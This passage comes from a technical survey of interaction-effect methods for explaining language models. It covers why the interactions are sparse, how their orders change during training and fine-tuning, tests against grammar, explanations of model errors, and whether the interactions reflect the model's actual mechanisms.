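This identity is standard in theoretical computer science. *A regularity lemma, and low-weight approximators, for low-degree polynomial threshold functions* (2009) gives it for yes-or-no functions under the name *total influence*.

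The average sensitivity divided by the variance is the average order of the Fourier terms, with each term weighted by its share of the variance. For the film review, the sensitivity is 140/64 and the variance is 71/64, so the average order is about 2.0. If the average order is d, terms of order k and above account for at most d/k of the variance. In the film review, terms of order 10 and above therefore account for at most a fifth of the variance.

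*Spectral Concentration and Learning* (Bun, 2022) treats this kind of approximation by low-order terms as a measure of how simple a function is. But a low-order approximation may still need many terms. A low-sensitivity score could spread its variance over all the millions of low-order combinations in a long text. For example, the mean of all the inputs has very low sensitivity but needs a separate term for each input.

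Low sensitivity makes it plausible that the strong Fourier terms each involve only a few words, as SPEX assumes. But SPEX also assumes that there are few strong terms, which further requires most words to have little influence on the score. For example, if a score depends on only eight words of a long text, all its nonzero Fourier terms involve only those words, so there can be at most 256 of them.

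Monotonicity can also limit sensitivity, if it holds for every mask and not just on average. A yes-or-no function of n units that never switches from yes to no when a unit is added has an average sensitivity of at most about 0.8√n. For 100 units this is about 8, compared with 100 for parity. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026) proves that a monotone function's Fourier weight is concentrated when its total influence is limited. Ren and colleagues' condition is weaker, because individual words may lower the score as long as the average rises.

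### Does the bias apply to language models on short inputs?

The most recent theory concerns transformers with random weights. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, almost every such transformer has at least one input where no single change affects the output. Only about 63% of random yes-or-no functions have such an input, so the bias toward low sensitivity is not just a result of there being more functions with low sensitivity.

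The theorem guarantees at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs, where N is the input length, D the width of the network and L its number of layers. For a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, as in LLaMA-7B, this is about N⁵⁹. There are 2ᴺ possible inputs, so the guarantee can apply only when N exceeds 500, and it doesn't cover a sentence with ten units.

A proof about very long inputs can be a poor guide to inputs of practical length. Kövér and colleagues' theorem, for example, also covers the function that copies the first bit, which transformers learn reliably at moderate lengths. Experiments are more informative at those lengths. Kövér and colleagues found that the sensitivities of randomly initialised transformers were heavily concentrated near zero under four ways of choosing the initial weights, and this bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

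Both groups study transformers that read a whole sequence and give one answer. Hahn and Rofin do not settle whether the same limits apply to models that read from left to right, as most language models do. Their proof concerns which solutions are stable, not how training proceeds. Their inputs are also strings of bits, whereas each position in a masked prompt holds either a particular word or a filler, and a model may respond smoothly to one kind of change and abruptly to the other.

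Writing out intermediate steps can remove the limit. A transformer that reports the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, needs to combine only two pieces of information at each step. Hahn and Rofin found that such solutions remained stable at lengths of around 300. A language model that reasons in writing could therefore produce an answer that depends on a high-order combination of prompt words, even if each token it writes depends on only a few earlier ones. An explanation that holds the written reasoning fixed would show mainly those simpler dependencies.

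A bias specific to transformers cannot fully explain the sparsity, because Ren and colleagues also found sparse AND effects in image classifiers, networks for three-dimensional shapes, and LSTMs trained on sentiment and grammar. Other architectures may have their own biases, or the cause may be in the training data.

### Redundancy in language

Text often gives the same information more than once. A review may contain several words of praise, and the grammar of a sentence often makes a missing word predictable. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) notes in its discussion of parity that functions with low sensitivity have this kind of redundant information spread across the input.

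Redundancy fits the third condition of the sparsity theorem well, since the score declines slowly if the remaining words still convey the message. It also keeps Fourier terms small. If any one of five words is enough to raise a score from 0 to 1, the score is 1 for 31 out of 32 random masks, because that is how often at least one of the words is kept. The rule therefore contributes a variance of only 0.03.

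Redundancy can help explain sparse Fourier lists and sparse lists that include OR interactions, but it makes the small number of AND effects harder to explain, because representing a rule about interchangeable words takes one AND effect for every combination of them.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Hahn and Rofin expect transformers to generalise well to the extent that real data has limited sensitivity, but their experiments use artificial functions. A more direct test would measure how redundancy in natural prompts affects the number of interactions.

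### How the orders change during training

Training may favour simple interactions, at least for a time. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the AND and OR effects of image, shape and text networks during training. The text networks were two small versions of BERT that classified film reviews. Before training, most of the total strength was in interactions of medium order. In the first phase of training, interactions of medium and high order weakened while those of low order strengthened. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of progressively higher order.

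The second phase began around when the gap between training and test loss started to widen, a common sign of overfitting. Ren and colleagues interpret the first phase as removing random patterns left over from the initial weights, and the second as learning patterns that generalise less and less well.

If the scores for ten units were independent random numbers, the total absolute strength of the interactions would peak at order 6. The peak at medium orders before training therefore does not show that the untrained networks were biased toward such interactions. It is also compatible with low sensitivity in untrained transformers, because sensitivity depends on Fourier weight, which is a different measure from total absolute strength.

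To explain the second phase, the researchers model training as a regression on AND functions with noise that gradually decreases. The noise variance for an order-k effect is 2ᵏσ², so high orders are the hardest to learn. In the simplest case, with only one effect to estimate, its AND function is active on a share 1/2ᵏ of the masks. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is

the true effect divided by (1 + 4ᵏσ²).

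When σ² is 0.01, this preserves 96% of an order-1 effect, 61% of an order-3 effect and only 9% of an order-5 effect. When σ² falls to 0.0001, it preserves 91% of the order-5 effect. High-order effects thus appear later, even though every effect was available to learn from the start.

The full model reproduced the measured distribution of orders at different stages of training, but the researchers took the target interactions from the finished network and chose the noise level that gave the best match at each stage. The model also assumes that the noise in different interactions is independent. The results support the sequence from low to high orders, but the model does not independently predict how many interactions a trained network will have.

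### Are late high-order interactions a sign of overfitting?

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found the same sequence in models trained to predict missing or next words, but with a different outcome. They altered a text collection to create *clones*, which preserve the statistical dependencies between tokens only up to a chosen order.

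They made each clone by starting from a held-out children's story and repeatedly replacing single tokens with ones that a simplified transformer proposed. The transformer's depth limits the order of the dependencies it can represent. Two layers allow order 3, four allow order 9 and six allow order 33. The clones are imperfect as text, and one made with two layers contains the phrase "He was very hungry lion the with not could play".

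The researchers then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT on the original stories and periodically tested it on the clones. Its loss on the order-3 and order-9 clones stopped improving after about 30,000 steps, but its loss on the order-33 clone was still improving when training ended at 100,000 steps. A small GPT-style model trained to predict the next token also stopped improving early on the low-order clones and kept improving on the high-order ones.

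Since the clones came from held-out text, the late improvement suggests that the models were learning complex patterns that generalise. This conflicts with treating high-order interactions in general as overfitting. However, the two studies measure slightly different things. Rende and colleagues limit the dependencies in a whole body of text, while the AND and OR effects describe how a model responds to masking within a single input. A model could learn a high-order pattern in the language and still need only two or three words to predict the next token in most sentences.

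The clones also differ in more than interaction order, since deeper models generally produce better text, and traces of the original stories may remain after the replacements. Even so, the results are evidence against the argument that networks rarely learn high-order patterns because such patterns are useless.

### Telling the explanations apart

The architecture, the text and the stage of training probably all contribute to the sparsity, but existing experiments rarely vary one while holding the others fixed. The simplest experiment would compare the same transformer with random and trained weights, on the same prompts and masks. If the interaction scores were about equally sparse in both cases, the architecture would be the likely cause. The comparison should include the share of variance at each Fourier order, because AND effects magnify small high-order fluctuations.

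To test the influence of the text, researchers could train two identical models, one on the original stories and one on clones limited to order 3, then analyse both on the same prompts. Fewer high-order interactions in the second model would suggest that these interactions come from the data. Training an LSTM on the same two collections would show whether the difference depends on using a transformer.

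To test the role of redundancy, a researcher could write pairs of prompts, one stating a fact once and the other stating it several times. If the explanation is right, repetition will make the average score fall more slowly as more of the input is masked. It will also increase the number of AND effects, but not the number of terms once OR interactions are allowed.

Researchers could separate useful high-order interactions from overfitted ones by using copies of a language model saved at different points in its training. They would test whether a surrogate predicts the correct next word in new text better when it keeps those interactions. If the interactions appear while the loss on new text is still falling, overfitting cannot be the main reason for them.

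The sparsity theorem needs a separate test. A researcher could estimate p, δ and η on one set of prompts and use them to predict the number of salient effects on another set before measuring the effects there. Comparing that prediction with one based only on the average count would show whether the theorem's quantities explain why some sentences have so many more interactions than others.

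## What have interactions shown about language models?

Researchers have used interaction effects to look for grammar in language models, explain wrong answers, track fine-tuning and decide which parts of a model to keep. In most of these studies, they calculate the effects and interpret them but don't edit the prompt or the model to check the interpretation.

### Do strong interactions follow grammar?

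Linguists know a good deal about which words in a sentence depend on each other, so researchers can compare interactions with grammar. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, began with artificial languages, where they could be sure which symbols had to interact. In one language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same, and the rest is random. They trained a small LSTM until it classified every string correctly, including held-out test strings. The network must therefore compare the first two symbols, and a good measure should find the strongest interaction between them.

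The other main language consists of nested round and square brackets, and each closing bracket must have the same type as its opening one. To score a measure, Jumelet and Zuidema rank a symbol's interactions with all the others by strength and record where its matching bracket falls, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Random interactions would give an average score of about 0.5.

They then repeated the test on a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that was fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Here the correct partner of each word is its *parent* in a dependency parse, a tree that links each word to the one it depends on. In "her acting never fails", the parent of "her" is "acting". The table gives the average ranks for two of the indices described earlier.

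| Task | Mask | Shapley interaction | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | zero embedding | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Brackets | same bracket, other type | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Brackets | sampled to fit the kept brackets | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| English sentences | zero embedding | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| English sentences | padding token | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| English sentences | words sampled by frequency | 0.71 | 0.70 |

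For brackets, the choice of mask matters far more than the choice of interaction index. Replacing a bracket with one of the other type works perfectly because it fits the rule that paired brackets must be of the same type. Suppose a valid string scores 1 and an invalid string scores 0. Swapping one bracket of a matching pair makes the string invalid, and swapping both makes it valid again. With the rest of the string intact, the pair's interaction is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. If the two brackets come from different pairs, the string stays invalid after both swaps, so their interaction is only 1.

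Choosing that mask requires already knowing the grammar, so it doesn't help someone who is trying to discover the grammar. Sampling brackets that fit the remaining ones works nearly as well and is more general, but it requires knowing which strings are likely.

The zero embedding is the worst mask on the controlled task but the best on English sentences. A method that works on a controlled task may therefore not work on natural language, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the *attribution generalisation problem*.

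The ranks of about 0.7 for English are well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but they are weak evidence of grammar because a word's parent is often right next to it. A measure that reflected only closeness would also score above 0.5. The highest rank in the English experiment, 0.76, came from a method that measures how far the score falls when both words are masked. That drop includes each word's individual effect, so it is not an interaction in the sense used here. The match with the parse was also only weakly correlated (0.14) with the model's judgement of the sentence.

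### Comparing words at the same distance

*Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of grammar from the effect of how close words are to each other. The researchers studied Wikipedia sentences with GPT-2, which predicts the next token from those before it, and BERT, which predicts a missing token from the text on both sides.

For each pair of tokens, they take the model's output for the full sentence, subtract the outputs with each token masked, and add the output with both masked. For "never" and "fails" in the invented film review, this gives the +5 found earlier. They then divide by the size of the full output, which is 2 here, to get 2.5. A real language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so they calculate a vector of interactions and use its length.

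Although this measure is called a Shapley–Taylor interaction, it uses only one context, the sentence with all its other words present. For a single output, it is the absolute value of the pair's OR effect. Taking the vector's length discards the sign, so the measure does not distinguish words that reinforce each other from words that repeat the same information.

In both models, interactions weakened as the two tokens got further apart and as the predicted token got further away. Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that matched on both distances. Within these groups, they correlated interaction strength with the number of links between the two tokens in the dependency parse. Every statistically significant correlation was negative, meaning that tokens closer together in the parse tended to interact more. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for tokens far apart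 in the sentence.

If these correlations had arisen by chance, about half of them should have been positive. This makes the study better evidence for grammar than the ranks for RoBERTa are.

Singhvi and colleagues also looked at idioms and other fixed expressions. The meaning of "break a leg" does not follow from its separate words, so they expected strong interactions within such phrases. They found these interactions in BERT at all distances, most clearly when the predicted token was nearby, but in GPT-2 only when the tokens were further from each other and from the prediction.

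But units that belong together do not always interact strongly. In a multilingual model tested on English, German and Turkish, tokens from the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general. The suggested reason is that a missing token is easy to guess from the rest of its word, so masking it removes little information.

The study's main weakness is that it compares only one model of each type. GPT-2 and BERT differ in more than the direction in which they process text, so the comparison cannot show why BERT's interactions follow grammar more closely. The researchers also measured probabilities, so some of the interactions may come from converting logits into probabilities.

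### A trolley problem with an easy answer

Interactions could be more useful in practice if they explained why a model makes a mistake. Kang and colleagues tried this with an altered version of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In the altered version, the trolley is heading away from the people, and you might strain yourself by pulling the lever because you have not stretched. There is no reason to pull it, so the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

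The score was the logit for "true", so negative effects pushed the model towards its mistake. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among both uses of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues say this suggests the model may have overfitted to the original problem, which uses the same words.

The interaction fits that explanation but does not establish it. A model that understood the altered problem would also have to combine these words, because the question is about pulling a lever to redirect a trolley. The word "away" changes the correct answer. If the model is repeating a memorised answer, replacing "away from" with "towards" should hardly change its score, and the same interaction should appear in the original problem.

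The interaction has a negative fourth-order Fourier coefficient, so its term lowers the score when an even number of the four words are present and raises it when an odd number are. If only this term mattered, removing any one of the words should make "true" more likely, and removing a second should make it less likely again. The words also appear in other effects, so finding the overall result requires an experiment.

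Kang and colleagues do not include such an experiment in their discussion of the case. A simple one would be to replace "trolley" with "cart" or "lever" with "switch", which leaves the correct answer unchanged, and count how often the model still answers "false". Equally small edits elsewhere in the prompt would show whether these words affect the model's answer more than others do.

### Tracing false completions

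Shen and colleagues traced two mistakes by OPT-1.3B. The model completed "Physicist Isaac Newton was born in the village of" with "Newton" instead of "Woolsthorpe-by-Colsterworth". Given a prompt in which Mike's mum had three kids, two of them called Luis and Drake, it predicted "Drake" instead of "Mike" as the name of the third.

The table lists the strongest effects that favoured each wrong answer, in log-odds.

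| Wrong answer | Effects of single words | Effects of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| "Newton" | "Newton" +6.26; "Physicist" +1.29; "of" +1.18; "village" +1.02 | "village" with "of" +1.57 |
| "Drake" | "Drake" +6.94; "name" +1.15 | "kids" with "Drake" +0.64; "are" with "Luis" +0.58; "mum" with "Drake" +0.42 |

In both cases, the word that the model repeats has by far the largest effect. With every other unit masked, "Newton" multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by more than 500. A method that scored only single words would probably have identified the same words, so these examples do little to show the value of interactions.

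A better example is the correct completion "chemical" in a sentence about brain cells that communicate "through electrical and". The pair "electrical, and" had the strongest effect on this prediction (+4.82), larger than the effect of either word alone.

Shen and colleagues report that removing the line break at the start of the prompt corrected the model's answer from "Drake" to "Mike". But the line break does not appear in any of the listed interactions, so this edit does not confirm them.

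Their list contains only effects that favour "Drake", but they believe the line break prevented the model from using "Mike". To find such a cause, a researcher could score the logit of "Drake" minus the logit of "Mike", so that each effect measures how much a combination favours the wrong answer over the right one. The line break would also have to be one of the units.

### What fine-tuning removes and adds

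*Supervised fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on examples of prompts and good answers. It often makes a model more useful, but it can also make it worse at other tasks or on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues followed the interactions during fine-tuning to find out why. They made seven runs:

| Training data | Models |
|---|---|
| Reddit comments labelled by emotion | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B |
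| Legal questions | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| General instructions | Gemma-3-4B |

In one study of fine-tuning, researchers used fewer than ten words of each prompt as units and calculated their AND and OR effects on the first token of the answer. At each point in training, they compared the strong interactions with those from before fine-tuning and sorted them into three groups. *Preserved* interactions had stayed strong since before fine-tuning, *removed* interactions were strong at the start but no longer were, and *newly emerged* interactions had become strong during fine-tuning.

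Two percentages describe the quality of each group. To measure *generalisability*, Zhang and colleagues fine-tune a second model on the same data and check which of the group's interactions appear in both models with the same sign. Generalisability is the percentage of the group's total absolute effect that comes from these shared interactions. The *uncancelled ratio* is the absolute value of the sum of the group's effects, divided by the sum of their absolute values. In the film review, the AND effects add up to +2 and their absolute values add up to 10, so the ratio is 20%.

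Most of the removal happened within about the first 1,000 training steps. The removed interactions were mostly high-order, and both of their percentages were close to zero. The preserved interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases their generalisability was above 50%. Few new interactions emerged at this stage.

Many more interactions emerged later. They were again mostly of high order, their effects largely cancelled each other out, and the second model rarely shared them. As they emerged, the gap between training and test loss widened, much as in the two phases of training from scratch. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise for a short time, and then the model overfits.

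Some of the removed and late interactions may not be noise, because effects that cancel can still describe a real pattern. In the film review, "never" and "fails" each have an effect of −1, and their pair has an effect of +2. The uncancelled ratio of these three effects is zero, but together they represent the double negative.

The sorting also exaggerates the turnover, because an interaction that falls just below the threshold and later rises above it again counts as newly emerged. Chen and colleagues found that the AND-OR procedure can return different interactions when researchers run it twice on the same model and sentence. Comparing two runs on an unchanged model would show how much of the apparent removal and emergence comes from the procedure itself.

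In a further test, Zhang and colleagues predicted the answer's first token using only one group of interactions at a time. Preserved interactions and those that emerged early gave a lower loss than removed interactions and those that emerged late. If a group's effects cancel completely, they sum to log-odds of 0, which gives every answer a probability of 0.5. A high loss for such a group therefore largely repeats the finding that its effects cancel.

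The first stage lasted 1,000 steps of 64 examples each, or 64,000 examples. That is about one pass through the emotion dataset, which has about 58,000 comments, and about four through the general instruction dataset, which has about 15,000 examples. Training continued for 30 passes, so in the later stage the models were seeing the same examples repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that collecting large fine-tuning datasets may add little value. Their experiment does not test this, because it repeats the same examples, whereas a larger dataset would supply new ones. The later interactions might not emerge, or might generalise better, if the training data kept changing.

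### Can interactions tell when to stop?

Zhang and colleagues propose using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning, but they do not compare this with the usual method of stopping when the loss on held-out examples no longer falls. A widening gap between training and test loss is not enough reason to stop, because the gap also widens when both losses are falling and the training loss falls faster. Stopping then would give up further improvement.

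Monitoring interactions also takes more computation than monitoring the loss, which needs only one run of the model. Calculating interactions takes 30 to 50 seconds per prompt, and measuring generalisability requires fine-tuning a second model. For the legal data, the two models were different sizes of Qwen2.5, so some of the patterns they shared may be specific to that family.

To test the proposal, researchers could choose one saved version of the model by its interactions and another by its held-out loss, then compare the two on examples that neither rule had used. Interactions would be worth computing if they regularly led to a better model or gave a reliable warning before the held-out loss began to rise.

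### Attention heads as units

Interactions can also be measured among parts of the model itself. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the *attention heads* of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which move information between positions in the text. They studied three layers, or 96 heads, at a time. They masked a head by setting its output to zero, and the score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. After testing 5,000 random sets of heads, they used the fitted interactions to choose which heads to keep.

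In early, middle and late layers, these choices gave higher accuracy on 111 other questions than both the choices based on single-head scores and the best of 5,000 random sets. Unlike the studies of wrong answers, this experiment used interactions to make choices and tested those choices on new data. But the test was small, and each question accounted for almost a percentage point of accuracy.

Interactions within a layer accounted for more of the variance in late layers than in early ones. Some of these interactions may come from the masking procedure. Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads to compensate for the masked ones, so the effect of keeping one head depended on how many others in its layer they kept.

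The meaning of such interactions depends on the score, as it does for words. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) also calculates Harsanyi dividends for heads, but uses the entropy of their attention patterns as the score. Entropy measures how varied the patterns are and does not directly measure the model's answers. Nearly every pair of heads in BERT's first layer had a dividend of about 6.215, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy.

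That number is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of inputs in the experiment. Two unrelated heads would get the same value if each produced a different pattern for every input, because 500 inputs would then be too few to show whether the patterns are related.

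## Are the strong interactions the patterns the model actually uses?

An interaction effect describes how a model's score changes when words are masked. Researchers disagree about whether it also describes a step the model takes to produce the score.

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which developed the AND-OR method, takes the stronger position. Its papers call the salient interactions "primitive inference patterns" that the model uses. Ren and colleagues, who belong to this group, list three properties that such patterns should have:

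- Only a few of them are strong for any one input.
- Their effects reproduce the score on every masked version of the input.
- The same ones recur across inputs of the same category.

Chen and colleagues and Lou and colleagues, from the same group, also look for recurrence across models.

Papers differ in how strongly they claim that interactions are the patterns a model actually uses. Ren and colleagues only try to explain the changes in a model's score with a small set of patterns, and they set aside whether interactions resemble human concepts. Qin and colleagues, who use the same framework, write that interactions "constitute the LLM's internal logic".

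Researchers who fit surrogates usually claim less. Butler and colleagues say that ProxySPEX identifies "what combinations of inputs matter", and they leave the question of how the model computes with those inputs to research on its internal parts. But they don't always separate these two questions. They warn that the interactions may not represent the model's reasoning when the trees fit poorly, which implies that the interactions do represent it when the fit is good.

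### Why a short, accurate list is not enough

Interaction effects can exactly reproduce any score function, so exact reproduction is no evidence for the strong claim. Reproducing the scores from a few effects is better evidence, since random scores need hundreds. Shen and colleagues found that the 50 to 200 strongest effects closely matched OPT-1.3B's scores on masked sentences, so the model's responses to masking follow a fairly simple rule.

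But one rule can have several short descriptions. Chen and colleagues give an example with five inputs, each 0 or 1:

f = x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + (x₄ or x₅).

This is a list of three AND effects and one OR effect. The OR term also equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅, so the same function can be written as a list of six AND effects. Both lists are exact, and both are short compared with the 32 possible sets. A network that computes f might use the effects in either list, or in neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that sparsity and an exact match are not yet enough to make interactions faithful primitives.

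The group's own explanation of sparsity also makes sparsity weaker evidence about the network's mechanism. Ren and colleagues attribute it to the task, not to the network's architecture or weights. If they are right, networks that solve the same task by very different internal steps should all have sparse interactions.

### Two programs with the same interactions

Two simple programs for scoring a double negative compute the same function in different ways. Their input always contains "impress", but "never" and "fails" may each be masked. Both programs start at +1. The first flips the sign for each negative word. The second subtracts 2 for each negative word and adds 4 if the input contains the stored phrase "never fails".

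| Negative words kept | Sign-flipping program | Stored-phrase program |
|---|---|---|
| none | +1 | +1 |
| never | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| fails | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| never, fails | 1 × (−1) × (−1) = +1 | 1 − 2 − 2 + 4 = +1 |

The AND effects are −2 for each word and +4 for the pair, with a constant of +1, which exactly matches the steps of the stored-phrase program. The sign-flipping program has the same AND effects, even though it has no rule for the pair. The Fourier expansion has just one term, the parity function of the two words, which looks more like the sign-flipping program. Because the two programs always give the same output, the AND effects and the Fourier expansion are correct for both.

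If two systems give the same score on every masked version of an input, any interaction measure that uses only the score function will assign them identical interactions, however different their internal steps are. Running the model on more masks or choosing another index cannot distinguish the two systems.

A new sentence might distinguish the two programs. Suppose both treat "seldom" as a negative word, but the stored-phrase program has not stored "seldom fails". The sign-flipping program gives "seldom fails to impress" a score of +1, and the stored-phrase program gives it −3. The interactions for the original sentence do not reveal this difference.

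The strong claim can be true of a particular network, such as HarsanyiNet, which was designed so that its interactions correspond to parts of the network. For an ordinary language model, the claim requires evidence that such parts exist.

### Recurrence across similar sentences

If an interaction is a reusable pattern, it should appear in more than one sentence. Ren and colleagues give an example from a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, where the combination of a motorbike's light and front wheel usually raised the score for "motorbike".

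Shen and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-1.3B with pairs of sentences that lead to the same next word. One pair described diabetes as "a disease that affects the body's ability to use" and "a condition that impairs the body's ability to use". The researchers took the strongest effects from each sentence and compared those involving only words found in both sentences.

The similarity measure divides the total overlap of the effects by their total combined size. An effect of +4 in one sentence and +2 in the other adds 2 to the overlap and 4 to the combined size. An effect that appears in only one sentence, or has opposite signs in the two, adds nothing to the overlap. The average similarity was 0.565 for the five strongest effects and fell steadily to 0.416 for the strongest 30. Similarity varied a lot between pairs of sentences, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

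Shen and colleagues call this relatively high transferability. The agreement is partial, though, and much of it may come from single words. In their example where the model predicts "line", the word "straight" alone has an effect of +9.65, while the next strongest effect is +0.62. If "straight" had the same effect in a second sentence, and the other four effects in each sentence had absolute values that added up to 2, the similarity would still be about 0.7 even if the two sentences shared no combination of words.

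Shen and colleagues report no baseline of unrelated sentences. A useful baseline would compare sentences that share just as many words but lead to different predictions. Reporting the similarity separately for each interaction order would show whether the effects of word combinations recur or only those of individual words.

### Agreement between models

Lou and colleagues looked for interactions shared by independently trained models. They compared selected pairs from about fifteen open models, including several versions of Qwen and LLaMA, Phi-4, Gemma-3-12B and the older BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. They took 20 prompts each from financial texts and Wikipedia, and used ten words in each prompt as the input units. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign in both.

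A model shared 2 to 22 of its salient effects with its partner and had 58 to 78 others, so about 3% to 28% were shared. The shared effects were stronger on average, mostly of lower order, and less likely to cancel each other out.

Lou and colleagues also report that shared interactions account for 61% to 77% of the score in pairs of newer models. They calculate this share from net effects, adding up the shared effects and the other effects separately, with their signs, and comparing the sizes of the two sums. If the shared effects add up to +2 and the others are +10 and −9, the shared part counts as 67%, although it makes up less than a tenth of the total absolute effect.

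They report no estimate of how much overlap would occur by chance. Ten words have 2,046 possible AND and OR effects. If two models each had 80 salient effects scattered at random among these, about three would coincide, and one or two of those would have the same sign. But salient effects tend to involve few words. If they all involved at most three, there would be only 350 possibilities, and about nine effects would coincide and have the same sign. An overlap of 22 would still be well above this, but an overlap of 2 would not.

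Low-order effects are also more likely to be shared by chance. If each model has five salient AND effects among the ten single words, an average of 2.5 will match by chance. If each has five among the 252 sets of five words, the average is 0.1. To control for this, researchers could shuffle the words in one model's list, keeping the number of effects at each order, and count the matches again.

The choice of target token also makes agreement more likely. Lou and colleagues chose the token with the best combined rank in the two models, so it was a likely continuation under both. This may also help explain why the shared effects are mostly positive and cancel less.

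On the other hand, the count may miss some real agreement. The AND-OR procedure can label a single word's effect as AND in one model and as OR in the other. It is also unstable. When Chen and colleagues ran it twice on the same BERT model and sentence, at most about 21% of the interactions matched. Some pairs of different models overlap by as much, although the two studies selected interactions differently. It is hard to tell how much two models differ without knowing how much each model's interactions vary between runs.

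Newer models agreed more with one another than with older ones such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B. Lou and colleagues suggest that advanced models converge on common inference patterns. But the models may equally have learned similar functions from similar text, and systems that compute the same function can work differently inside, as the sign-flipping and stored-phrase programs show.

Chen and colleagues treat an interaction that recurs across models as a sign of faithfulness, and an interaction found in only one model as possible overfitting. This confuses faithfulness with usefulness. A pattern found in many models is more likely to be useful, but a faithful explanation of one model also has to include the patterns that only it learned, such as a shortcut that leads it to a wrong answer.

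### What happens when only the formatting changes

Qin and colleagues studied a much smaller change. They took multiple-choice questions from ARC (school science) and MMLU (exams in many subjects) and put each one into five templates that differed only in details such as "Answers" or "ANSWERS", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". They used the words of the question and its options as the units, so they could compare the same interactions under every template.

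A model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made it switch from the correct option, dogs, to chickens. The interaction effect of "lay, eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT, lay, eggs, dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

Qin and colleagues sort the salient interactions into three classes. The last column gives each class's share when changing the template also changed the answer, pooled over all the questions.

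| Class | What happens to the effect | Share when the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sign | switches between positive and negative | about 50% |
| Same sign, different effect | more than doubles or falls by more than half | 43–47% |
| Same sign, similar effect | stays within a factor of two | 3–7% |

Some instability is unavoidable when the score changes, because the effects add up to the score. More surprisingly, many interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. This was true of 60% to 80% of the salient interactions in the individual cases that Qin and colleagues examined, and of the majority across all the questions.

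To compare models, they define a measure called *interaction-based prompt sensitivity* (IPS). They first scale the effects under each template so that the largest has a size of 1, and keep every interaction above 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. If a and b are the scaled effects of an interaction under the two templates, its sensitivity is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|)/2).

IPS is the average over these interactions, all pairs of templates and all questions. An unchanged effect contributes 0, and one that doubles contributes 0.67. An effect that disappears or reverses contributes the maximum of 2, so a change from +0.2 to −0.01 counts as much as one from +1 to −1.

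The 50 open models scored between 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral-7B-v0.3), which is high. Pairing a salient effect of 0.2 with an unrelated effect of 0.02 would give a sensitivity of 2 if their signs differed and 1.64 if they matched, or 1.82 on average. By this rough benchmark, the most sensitive models' interactions are almost unrelated across templates. The exact benchmark depends on how the effects are distributed, and researchers could measure it by comparing lists from different questions.

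### Four factors that lower the sensitivity

Qin and colleagues identify four factors that go with lower sensitivity. The table gives an example of the first three on ARC.

| Factor | More sensitive model | IPS | Less sensitive model | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on instructions | Llama-3-8B | 1.66 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.47 |
| Larger size | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 1.68 | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 1.27 |
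| Dense architecture | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.58 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.48 |

The third factor is whether a model is *dense*, using all its parameters for every token, or a *mixture of experts*, sending each token through only some of its sub-networks. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the template may send the same question through different sub-networks. In four pairs with similar numbers of active parameters, the mixture-of-experts model was always more sensitive. The Mistral family is an exception, because its mixture-of-experts model was slightly less sensitive. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses about 13 billion parameters per token, scored 1.70, while the dense Mistral-7B scored 1.75. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the difference in active parameters.

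The fourth factor is putting solved examples in the prompt. For most models, the first example lowered IPS more than later ones did. However, the prompts with examples also included an instruction to choose the single best answer, which the basic templates lack, so the instruction may account for part of the drop.

The ranking of the models hardly changed when Qin and colleagues varied the threshold for salient interactions between 0.05 and 0.20. They also found the same four factors when they paraphrased or reordered open-ended instructions.

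Low-order interactions, which involve up to a third of the units, were the least sensitive to the template, and high-order interactions were the most sensitive. All four factors mainly stabilised the low-order interactions and left the high-order ones about as unstable as before.

### Unstable reasoning or an unstable description?

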